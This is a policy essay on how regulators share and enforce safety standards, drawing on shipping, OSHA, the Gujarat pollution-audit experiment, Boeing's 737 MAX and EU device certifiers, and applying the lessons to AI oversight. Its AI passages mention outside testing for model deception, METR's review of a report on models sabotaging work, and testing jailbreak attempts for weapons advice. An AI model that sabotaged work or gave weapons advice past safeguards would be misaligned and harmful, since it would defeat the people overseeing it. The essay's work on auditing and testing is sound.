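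Freeman and Rossi argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that merging agencies will not solve the problems of overlap, and that Congress and the president should use firmer tools, such as legal duties to consult, formal agreements and joint rules. ACUS has made similar recommendations. The binding tools look the most promising. In 2010, EPA and NHTSA issued a joint rule on cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy, so manufacturers could design one fleet to meet both sets of standards. Agreements alone guarantee little. American food agencies had about 70 in 2005, and GAO still called the system fragmented.

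### Floors and ceilings

A legislature can leave the sector regulators in place and set a minimum for all of them. Much then depends on whether the general rule is a floor, which others may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose that a national law limits a chemical in the air to 10 units, and that two states want different limits:

| National limit of 10 is | State that wants 5 (stricter) | State that wants 15 (looser) |
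|---|---|---|
| A floor | Keeps 5 | Must apply 10 |
| A ceiling | Must apply 10 | Keeps 15 |
| Both | Must apply 10 | Must apply 10 |

"Floor" and "ceiling" refer to the level of protection, so a lower numerical limit counts as a higher level. American limits on contaminants in drinking water are a floor, so a state may set tighter ones. American car safety standards are both a floor and a ceiling, because a state standard on the same point must be identical to the federal one. Manufacturers prefer this because one design then suits every state.

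The EU's AI Act mostly sets both a minimum and a maximum. National governments may not add their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows it, but they may give workers more protection in how employers use AI. A government that disliked the machinery exemption could therefore probably restrict how employers use an AI forklift, but not change what the maker must build into it.

A ceiling harms the public most when the general rule is weak or old. If the national limit of 10 turns out to be dangerous, every state has to wait for the national legislature to change it. Under a floor, the first worried state can set a stricter limit, and the others can see whether industry copes. The drawback of a floor is that limits vary from state to state. This is a modest burden for a factory, which stays in one place, but a larger one for AI software, which a company sells everywhere at once.

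### Ships under lax flags

A minimum standard is of little use if the government that should enforce it does not want to. This has been a problem in shipping for decades. A ship follows the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose among many flags. Registries such as Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands earn fees from foreign owners, so each has some reason to be lenient, as the American thrift supervisor was with Countrywide. Treaties set minimum standards for hulls, lifeboats, crews and pollution, but each flag state enforces them on its own ships.

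Ports provide the second check. In 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany, and in 1982 a group of European maritime authorities signed an agreement in Paris to inspect foreign ships under common procedures. An inspector who finds serious defects can detain the ship until the owner repairs it. The ports apply the treaties even to ships from countries that never signed them, so staying out of a treaty brings no advantage.

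The Paris authorities also publish each flag's record, in lists long known as white, grey and black. The method has treated a detention rate of 7% as the borderline and allowed for luck. A flag with *N* inspections over three years goes on the black list if its detentions exceed:

*0.07 × N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)*

For 100 inspections the formula gives 11.7, so a flag with twelve or more detentions is on the black list. With minus signs in place of the plus signs, it gives 2.3, so a flag with two or fewer is on the white list. Inspectors visit the riskiest ships about every six months and the safest only every two or three years. Ships with a badly ranked flag and repeated detentions can be barred from the region's ports. An owner who picks a lax flag therefore saves on maintenance but faces more inspections and delays.

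Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the white list for years, which suggests that a registry can compete for foreign owners without letting standards collapse. The lists may not be the cause, since large registries also have a reputation to protect. The system also affects only ships that need to use these ports. Since 2022, for example, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil under obscure or false flags to buyers who make fewer checks.

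For AI, the closest equivalent to a port in shipping is a market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a system there, wherever it is based, so a company that wants European customers can't avoid the rules by moving its headquarters to a lenient country. The check is weaker for models that anyone can download, because they can reach users without being sold in that market.

### What an equivalence test needs

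Under an equivalence test, a sector that wants its own rules must show that they protect people as well as the general rule does, which it doesn't usually have to do. Until it shows this, the general rule applies. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act includes such a clause for some products, but it has no track record yet. An American version has existed for more than fifty years.

The 1970 law that created OSHA lets a state run its own workplace safety programme if its standards are "at least as effective" as the federal ones. OSHA approves each state's plan, monitors it and can withdraw approval. When OSHA tightens a standard, these states normally have six months to match it. In 2012 Arizona passed a law that let house builders work up to 15 feet above the ground without the usual fall protection, which the federal rule requires from 6 feet. OSHA objected, and in early 2015 it formally rejected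 the state's standard. Arizona, which risked losing its authority over construction sites, returned to 6 feet.

The test worked, though it took nearly three years, because OSHA could point to a particular federal rule. Both rules specified a height, so nobody could seriously argue that 15 feet was as safe as 6. Most comparisons are harder. If a medical law requires makers to "manage risk" and a general AI law requires them to check their training data for bias, an official can find the two equivalent only by being vague about what is being compared. A workable test has to specify the provision of the general rule, the provision that replaces it and, where possible, a common measure of the result. For an emergency brake, the measure could be the share of people in its path that it fails to detect.

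Who makes the comparison matters as much as the comparison itself. Under European data protection law, for example, which concerns privacy and not physical safety, companies may send personal data freely to a foreign country only if the European Commission finds the protection there adequate. With a great deal of trade at stake, the Commission approved arrangements for the United States in 2000 and again in 2016. The EU's Court of Justice, which is independent of the Commission, struck down the first in 2015 and the second in 2020, holding that American law did not give Europeans essentially equivalent protection against surveillance. By then the arrangements had been in place for fifteen years and four years. It would be better for the first decision to come from a body that does not also promote the trade.

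A test should also set a date when the general rule starts to apply if the sector has not yet proved its case, because otherwise the sector gains from delay. A finding of equivalence should expire unless somebody renews it, since a sector's law may be equivalent at the time of the finding and weaker five years later. OSHA's six-month rule addresses the same problem when the federal standard changes, by requiring states to keep up.

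### One number for every sector

A more limited general rule would have all sectors share one measure, such as a single value of a statistical life or a single maximum risk. The Department of Transportation already uses the same value of a statistical life for aircraft and cars, but its agencies still regulate them very differently, because a shared value does not determine who must prove safety.

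A single rule could set a maximum risk for every sector. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates most kinds of workplace, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, employers must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Executive first worked out this scheme for nuclear power and later applied it across industries, so a common threshold is possible in practice. However, the scheme did nothing for people exposed to radon at work, because most employers had never measured the gas. American agencies could not agree on one acceptable level of risk even for radiation.

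*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan's study for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, draws lessons for AI from nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, developers have to show that their products meet it, and inspectors check the products before and after approval. AI companies instead mostly watch for loosely defined warning signs and may then take loosely defined action, without mandatory outside checks. That description fits the United States better than the European Union, where the Commission can now fine the developers of the most powerful models.

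The four industries share this procedure much more than they share a number. Airliner rules aim at less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion flight hours, while FDA's figure for drug residues in meat was a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million. Neither carries over to AI directly, and the choice of unit can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that a government allowed each developer a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing a catastrophe. With ten developers over twenty years, the chance of at least one would be:

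*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(10 × 20) ≈ 2%*

The public might accept the risk from one model but refuse the combined risk from many, so a threshold should state whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry.

Measurement is the harder problem. Aircraft engineers know how often parts fail, so they can calculate how often several will fail together. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a model that helps a stranger build a weapon, and much of that risk depends on what the stranger does. For now, a common AI threshold would be more useful for deciding how demanding tests should be than for passing or failing models. It would also give regulators a shared basis for comparison, so that one could ask why another tolerates ten times the risk.

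### The case against a single AI law

The broader debate is over horizontal AI laws, which apply across sectors, and vertical ones, which cover one use or technology. In February 2023, the Carnegie Endowment compared the EU's draft AI Act with China's separate rules for recommendation algorithms and generated content. It concluded that neither approach works alone, because a horizontal law cannot be specific enough for every use, and many separate vertical laws are costly to obey and enforce. Even China had added a horizontal tool, a register of algorithms that serves several of its rules.

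A uniform requirement can be too strict in one place and too lax in another, according to an article on the AI Act in the Network Law Review. Suppose no safety system were allowed to miss more than 5% of dangers. A forklift brake that meets people in its path 1,000 times a year could miss 50 of them and still comply. But the rule would ban a program that gives doctors a second opinion on scans if it missed 20% of tumours. If the doctors miss 10% on their own and their mistakes are independent of the program's, using both would reduce the share missed to 2%. The article makes a similar point about explanations, which may help a doctor weigh a diagnosis but are of little use in a car that must brake at once.

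This is a strong argument against uniform numerical requirements but a weaker one against a uniform law. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and leaves the details to standards, which can differ by sector. The article recommends such sector-specific standards, with more abstract ones above them. The remaining danger is that a requirement essential in one field spreads to others where it does little.

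The political objection to a single law is that it can be weakened in every sector at once. One amendment postponed the EU's high-risk rules for hiring, schools and policing together. Colorado's 2024 Act covered jobs, loans and more, and the legislature replaced all of it before any part applied, while New York City's narrow law on hiring tools stayed in force. Suppose five separate sector rules each have a 20% chance of being weakened in a given year. On average, one of the five weakens. If one law covers all five sectors and has the same 20% chance, the average loss is the same, but protections in all five sectors weaken together. A single law protects better on average only if it is harder to weaken than a sector rule.

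A single rule for all sectors may well be harder to weaken quietly. Doctors, unions and consumer groups fought over the European amendment for months, and the Parliament failed to get all industrial products moved out of the Act's direct reach. By contrast, FSIS postponed its tests for stuffed chicken by notice, and FDA loosened its treatment of medical software through guidance, both without a vote. Agencies can also easily reverse their interpretations of existing rules. The Carnegie Endowment notes that American requirements to explain algorithmic credit decisions changed between the Trump and Biden administrations. No one has counted how often general and sector rules weaken, so the comparison rests on cases like these.

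A general law is also harder to keep up to date. AI changes every few months, so the legislature must be able to amend the law often. But each amendment reopens the whole law to negotiation, and the industries that lost last time can try again. A sector regulator can update one rule without giving other industries a chance to renegotiate theirs.

### A central body behind the sector regulators

Several proposals would keep the sector regulators and add a central AI body to support them. Britain's 2023 white paper promised such a body inside government to monitor risks across the economy and look for gaps between regulators. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, went further with a bill to create an AI Authority that would review regulators' powers and align their approaches. The bill lapsed at the 2024 election, and he reintroduced it in 2025 without the government's backing.

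The Network Law Review article proposes that European countries give such bodies the power to convene the authorities that enforce the AI Act in each sector, because the Act requires governments to arrange coordination but doesn't specify how. It also proposes a central office for incidents. Harm usually appears where a system is used, but the developer is often best placed to correct the system, so a problem found in a hospital has to be reported to the developer, and the correction has to reach every other user. Computer security already has public catalogues of known software flaws, which could serve as a model or handle AI incidents too.

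A central body of this kind could test a model once and share the results with the medical, financial and workplace regulators, who would otherwise each need their own specialists. It could also notice when complaints from different industries have the same cause. Advice would not be enough to get the model repaired, though. If no sector regulator can order the developer to repair it, the central body needs that power, or someone has to pass the complaint to a body that has it. The closest existing example is the EU's AI Office, which has powers over developers of general-purpose models.

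The American liaison group shows the risk of relying on goodwill to sustain such a body, but voluntary coordination does not always lapse. Britain's competition, data protection, communications and financial regulators have worked together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum since the early 2020s. The forum continued after the change of government in 2024, possibly because its members do not take daily orders from ministers. An American AI body made up of agencies whose heads change with the president would need a statute, its own budget and at least one decision that its member agencies cannot make without it.

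## Who should set and check standards so that they are not weakened?

The American limit on *Salmonella* in stuffed chicken is still in force, but nobody tests whether products meet it. A general law can fail in the same way as a sector rule, because both protect people only if somebody checks compliance and has no reason to ignore violations. Governments have tried many ways to arrange such checks.

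### Regulators with a second job

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. These duties conflicted, because delaying a reactor over safety concerns also held back the industry the commission was supposed to promote. In the early 1970s some of its engineers complained that it was dismissing their doubts about emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor core from melting. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency.

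Many of the staff moved to NRC and kept their old habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced NRC's work. The separation has also weakened recently. In 2024 Congress told NRC to write into its mission that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An executive order in May 2025 told NRC to reconsider the ALARA duty, and a year later NRC proposed dropping it. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, with about four years left in his term.

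The FAA also had a duty to promote its industry until 1996. That May a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and Congress removed the duty a few months later. The lawmakers who settled the final text said they wanted to correct a public perception and did not expect the FAA to change how it worked. The FAA no longer had a promotional duty when it approved the 737 MAX in 2017.

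The conflict of interest was sharpest in offshore oil, where the Minerals Management Service sold drilling leases, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. By the end of 2011 the Interior Department had divided the agency's work among separate offices for leasing, revenue and safety, but all three still answered to the same secretary. In 2016 the safety office tightened its rules on the equipment that seals a well, and in 2019 it loosened them under a president who wanted more drilling.

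It is hard to tell how much these separations achieved, because each came with new rules, new money and public attention. They probably help with everyday decisions, because one manager no longer has to weigh an inspection against a lease sale, but they do little to stop a president or Congress that wants weaker rules.

Britain has been moving the other way. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes a 2021 law that required the medicines regulator to consider how attractive the country is to drug companies. Since 2023 the two main financial regulators have had a secondary objective to support growth and international competitiveness. Experts interviewed for the report thought such duties could compromise safety without much public benefit. The report also notes that two-thirds of medicines with fast-track approval generally do no better than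 existing treatments, and that they have more safety problems. The fast-track finding is weak evidence about growth duties, since countries also speed up approvals because patients ask for it.

The financial regulators' objectives at least have a clear order, with growth below stability and consumer protection. This ranking helps when officials see a conflict and have to choose, but it helps less with decisions that draw little attention, such as how many weeks to spend on a review, where officials can put growth first without having to admit it.

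The main public bodies that examine advanced AI models are all part of larger institutions that promote the industry. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the department responsible for growing the technology sector. The American testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which in 2025 also told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes the use of AI in industry.

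### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Governments often leave the checking to private auditors. The best evidence on how to organise them comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required the state's most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, and most of the plants made textiles. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

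The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that came under this part of the scheme. The researchers put about half of them, chosen by lot, into a reformed system with four changes:

- Each plant got an auditor at random and had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random fifth of the readings.
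- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

The most accurate half of the auditors then received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average fee the same:

*½ × 52,500 + ¼ × 40,000 + ¼ × 35,000 = 45,000 rupees*

Repeating a fifth of the readings is enough to make lying risky. If an auditor filed false reports on ten plants, and each had a one in five chance of a repeat check, the chance of at least one check would be:

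*1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%*

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited plants under the old system, so the researchers could check both groups of auditors against independent measurements.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over repeat checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 points |
| Audits that put chimney particles just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
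| Repeat checks that found them there | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, a fall of 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre behind the study. Nearly all of the measurable fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely. The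 regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. They tentatively estimated the benefit at $7,300 per plant and the cost at $1,300, counting only the capital cost of pollution controls. Collusion between auditors and engineers might also take longer than two years to develop.

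Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across Gujarat. India's national rules of August 2025 also require random assignment and bar auditors with ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could still damage the auditors' credibility.

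### Boeing's own inspectors

Many of the people who checked Boeing's 737 MAX for the FAA were Boeing employees. The FAA has long delegated part of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, because it cannot hire enough specialists and the maker's engineers know the design best. But Boeing paid and managed these employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites an internal survey in which 39% of them perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

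In both 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly. House Transportation Committee staff concluded that Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical because it wanted to avoid closer FAA scrutiny, as quoted by Good Morning America. They listed conflicted representation as one of five main causes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The FAA was also at fault because it sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

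Delegation had worked for decades before this, and American airlines built their safety record under it. Its weakness was that the FAA relied on Boeing's own account of which systems were dangerous to decide where to focus. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. If outside engineers had reassessed a random fifth of Boeing's classifications, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, they would have had a one in five chance of examining MCAS, and Boeing's staff would have known that their work might be checked.

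In 2020 Congress restricted the FAA's delegation of certification work on safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections. The inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, still found it unclear whether the FAA could identify the next serious risk at the Boeing unit that does this work on its behalf. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final airworthiness certificates for its new jets.

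### Europe's device certifiers

In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify most medical devices above the lowest risk class. The maker chooses and pays its certifier, as plants in Gujarat did with their auditors before the reform. This arrangement failed to stop fraud at the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse. For years the company filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The certifier announced its visits in advance, so staff had time to hide the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010 after surgeons reported ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants.

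In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty under the old law to make unannounced visits or test devices, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A new law adopted that year requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and national authorities now examine the certifiers more closely, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. The stricter rules left too few certifiers for the number of devices, and the EU has had to postpone its deadlines.

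The AI Act follows the same model. A maker whose high-risk system needs outside assessment may pick any certifier that covers such systems. But a public authority takes the certifier's place for systems used by the police and immigration authorities, so lawmakers could have written the Act differently for other uses. No high-risk system needs an AI Act certificate in 2026, because the requirements start in December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, makers of AI for hiring or lending will assess their own systems.

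### Who tests the most powerful AI models?

At the start of 2026, a handful of organisations did most of the outside testing of frontier models. They included non-profits such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and the British and American government institutes. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people in the world specialised in this work. Developers took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts that let them influence what outsiders tested and could publish. Most testers had the same access as an ordinary customer. The few who saw a model before its release often had days to test it, and rarely more than a few weeks.

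The money came from philanthropy and from the developers. Brundage and colleagues compare the danger of developers paying their own testers to the rubber-stamping in finance before the 2008 crisis. But a tester who takes no money from a developer still needs its permission to examine the next model. An AI tester who publishes an embarrassing result risks losing that access, much as a Gujarat auditor who reported a polluter risked losing a fee. Changing who pays would therefore not be enough, because somebody other than the developer would also have to decide which testers get access.

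The amount published about outside testing varies. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. Britain's institute publishes more than most, but still a limited amount. One of the better examples is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. METR saw an unredacted version of a related safety document and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

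The EU has gone furthest towards making such testing routine. Its code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The American accord of September 2026 also provides for outside audits, but each company can choose its own auditor.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy could pay for audits instead, but they think the evidence is too thin to recommend any one of these. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that inspects accounting firms. Some people interviewed by Smakman and Davies thought that fees gave companies leverage over their regulators. A compulsory levy has an advantage over fees because a company cannot withhold it to punish a critical report. A levy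 of 0.1% on developers with combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, somewhat more than the £66 million Britain's institute receives.

The Gujarat experiment's random assignment and repeat checks would be harder to copy for AI than its funding. Random assignment needs interchangeable auditors, but AI testers specialise, for example in biology or deception. Testers also need time to learn how a company's systems work, so a regulator might assign them for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits. Developers often alter models without notice, so they would have to keep an unchanged copy for repeat checks. Otherwise, a second tester who got a different result could not tell whether the first was wrong.

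### Investigators, deadlines, publicity and lawsuits

Some safeguards work from outside the regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot write rules or impose fines. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because its investigators often have to criticise that department's agencies. The department must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, but it can refuse them. After two trains collided head-on in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for automatic train control. Congress did not require it until after the Chatsworth crash almost forty years later. The board's independence also depends on the president not removing its members, and in May 2025 Trump dismissed its vice chairman.

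The board has already investigated AI in cars. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida, it recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict driving aids to the conditions they suit. Tesla did not formally respond for years and recalled Autopilot only at the end of 2023. The United States has no equivalent board for chatbots and AI agents, so the public depends largely on what developers choose to disclose.

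A legal deadline helps if missing it hurts somebody with influence. In 1984 Congress doubted that EPA would act on the burial of hazardous waste, so it banned companies from putting untreated waste in the ground after certain dates unless EPA had set treatment standards by then. Chemical companies now needed EPA to finish on time, and it issued the last set in May 1990, when the final deadline fell. But the work was rushed, and a court threw out part of those standards in 1992. Deadlines are easier to miss when missing them has no automatic consequence. EPA is late with its rule on asbestos in old buildings, and a study cited by Smakman and Davies found that companies missed the deadline for 47% of the follow-up studies they owed on European cancer medicines. The EU's deadline for AI rules in machinery also has no automatic consequence, although lawmakers could have made the AI Act apply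 in full if the Commission was late.

Publishing inspection results lets customers punish bad companies even when regulators do not. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and two economists found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about a fifth. A later reanalysis attributed the fall to the end of a regional *Salmonella* outbreak. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, large plants receive public pollution ratings from one to five stars. According to J-PAL, pilot results suggest that the ratings prompt the regulator to act. There is not yet evidence that they make the air cleaner. AI developers publish reports on their own models, which is closer to self-assessment than to independent inspection.

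The public's right to sue matters most when a regulator is too friendly with a company. In 1992 the campaign group Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, which ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina, for discharging too much mercury into a river. Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first, and Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint. The state settled for $100,000 the day before Friends of the Earth could file. The group sued anyway, and a judge found 489 violations of the mercury limit and imposed a penalty of $405,800. In 2000 the Supreme Court confirmed that the group had standing to bring the case. But companies can sue too, and makers and users of methylene chloride sued and got EPA's limit on the chemical struck down.

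People harmed by AI have fewer routes to court. Colorado's new law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and the EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. In the United States, victims can still sue for negligence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that courts could use voluntary AI safety standards to judge what a careful developer would have done. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats had none. Such a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the victim has to prove what caused it.

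### Rules about procedures and rules about results

The kind of rule also affects what a checker can discover. A result rule sets an outcome, such as the 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre that Gujarat allows from a boiler chimney. A process rule tells a company how to manage safety, for example by identifying hazards, writing procedures and training staff. After Deepwater Horizon, the Interior Department introduced a process rule that made offshore companies adopt safety management systems. This made sense because nobody can list every way a well might blow out, and a rule based only on the number of blowouts takes effect too late.

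Process rules are easier than result rules to follow without improving safety. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that companies and officials followed the formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge. Companies can cheat on result rules too. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly only during emissions tests, and Gujarat's auditors made up readings. But in both cases, an outsider with the right instrument exposed the cheating. When a company follows its safety process only on paper, an inspector who returns may find the same tidy records again.

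Most binding AI rules concern processes. For example, the AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, and California requires the largest developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. Brundage and colleagues observe that such frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards, so outsiders have little to verify. A company can easily keep a promise to "take appropriate measures". Smakman and Davies recommend that regulators or other independent bodies choose the measures. Similarly, an independent committee advises on Britain's carbon emissions limits, Parliament sets them, and the committee reports on progress every year.

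AI regulators could ask for claims that somebody else can test. Suppose a developer states that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to get weapons advice from its model succeed. An assigned tester makes 300 attempts of the kind the claim covers, using prompts the developer has never seen, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1 in 100, the chance of that would be:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%*

The test would support the developer's claim only for those kinds of attempts. A determined attacker will try others, and testers cannot be sure they have found the worst possible failure. A regulator would still need a process rule requiring the developer to look for new attacks, and a repeat test whenever the developer found one.
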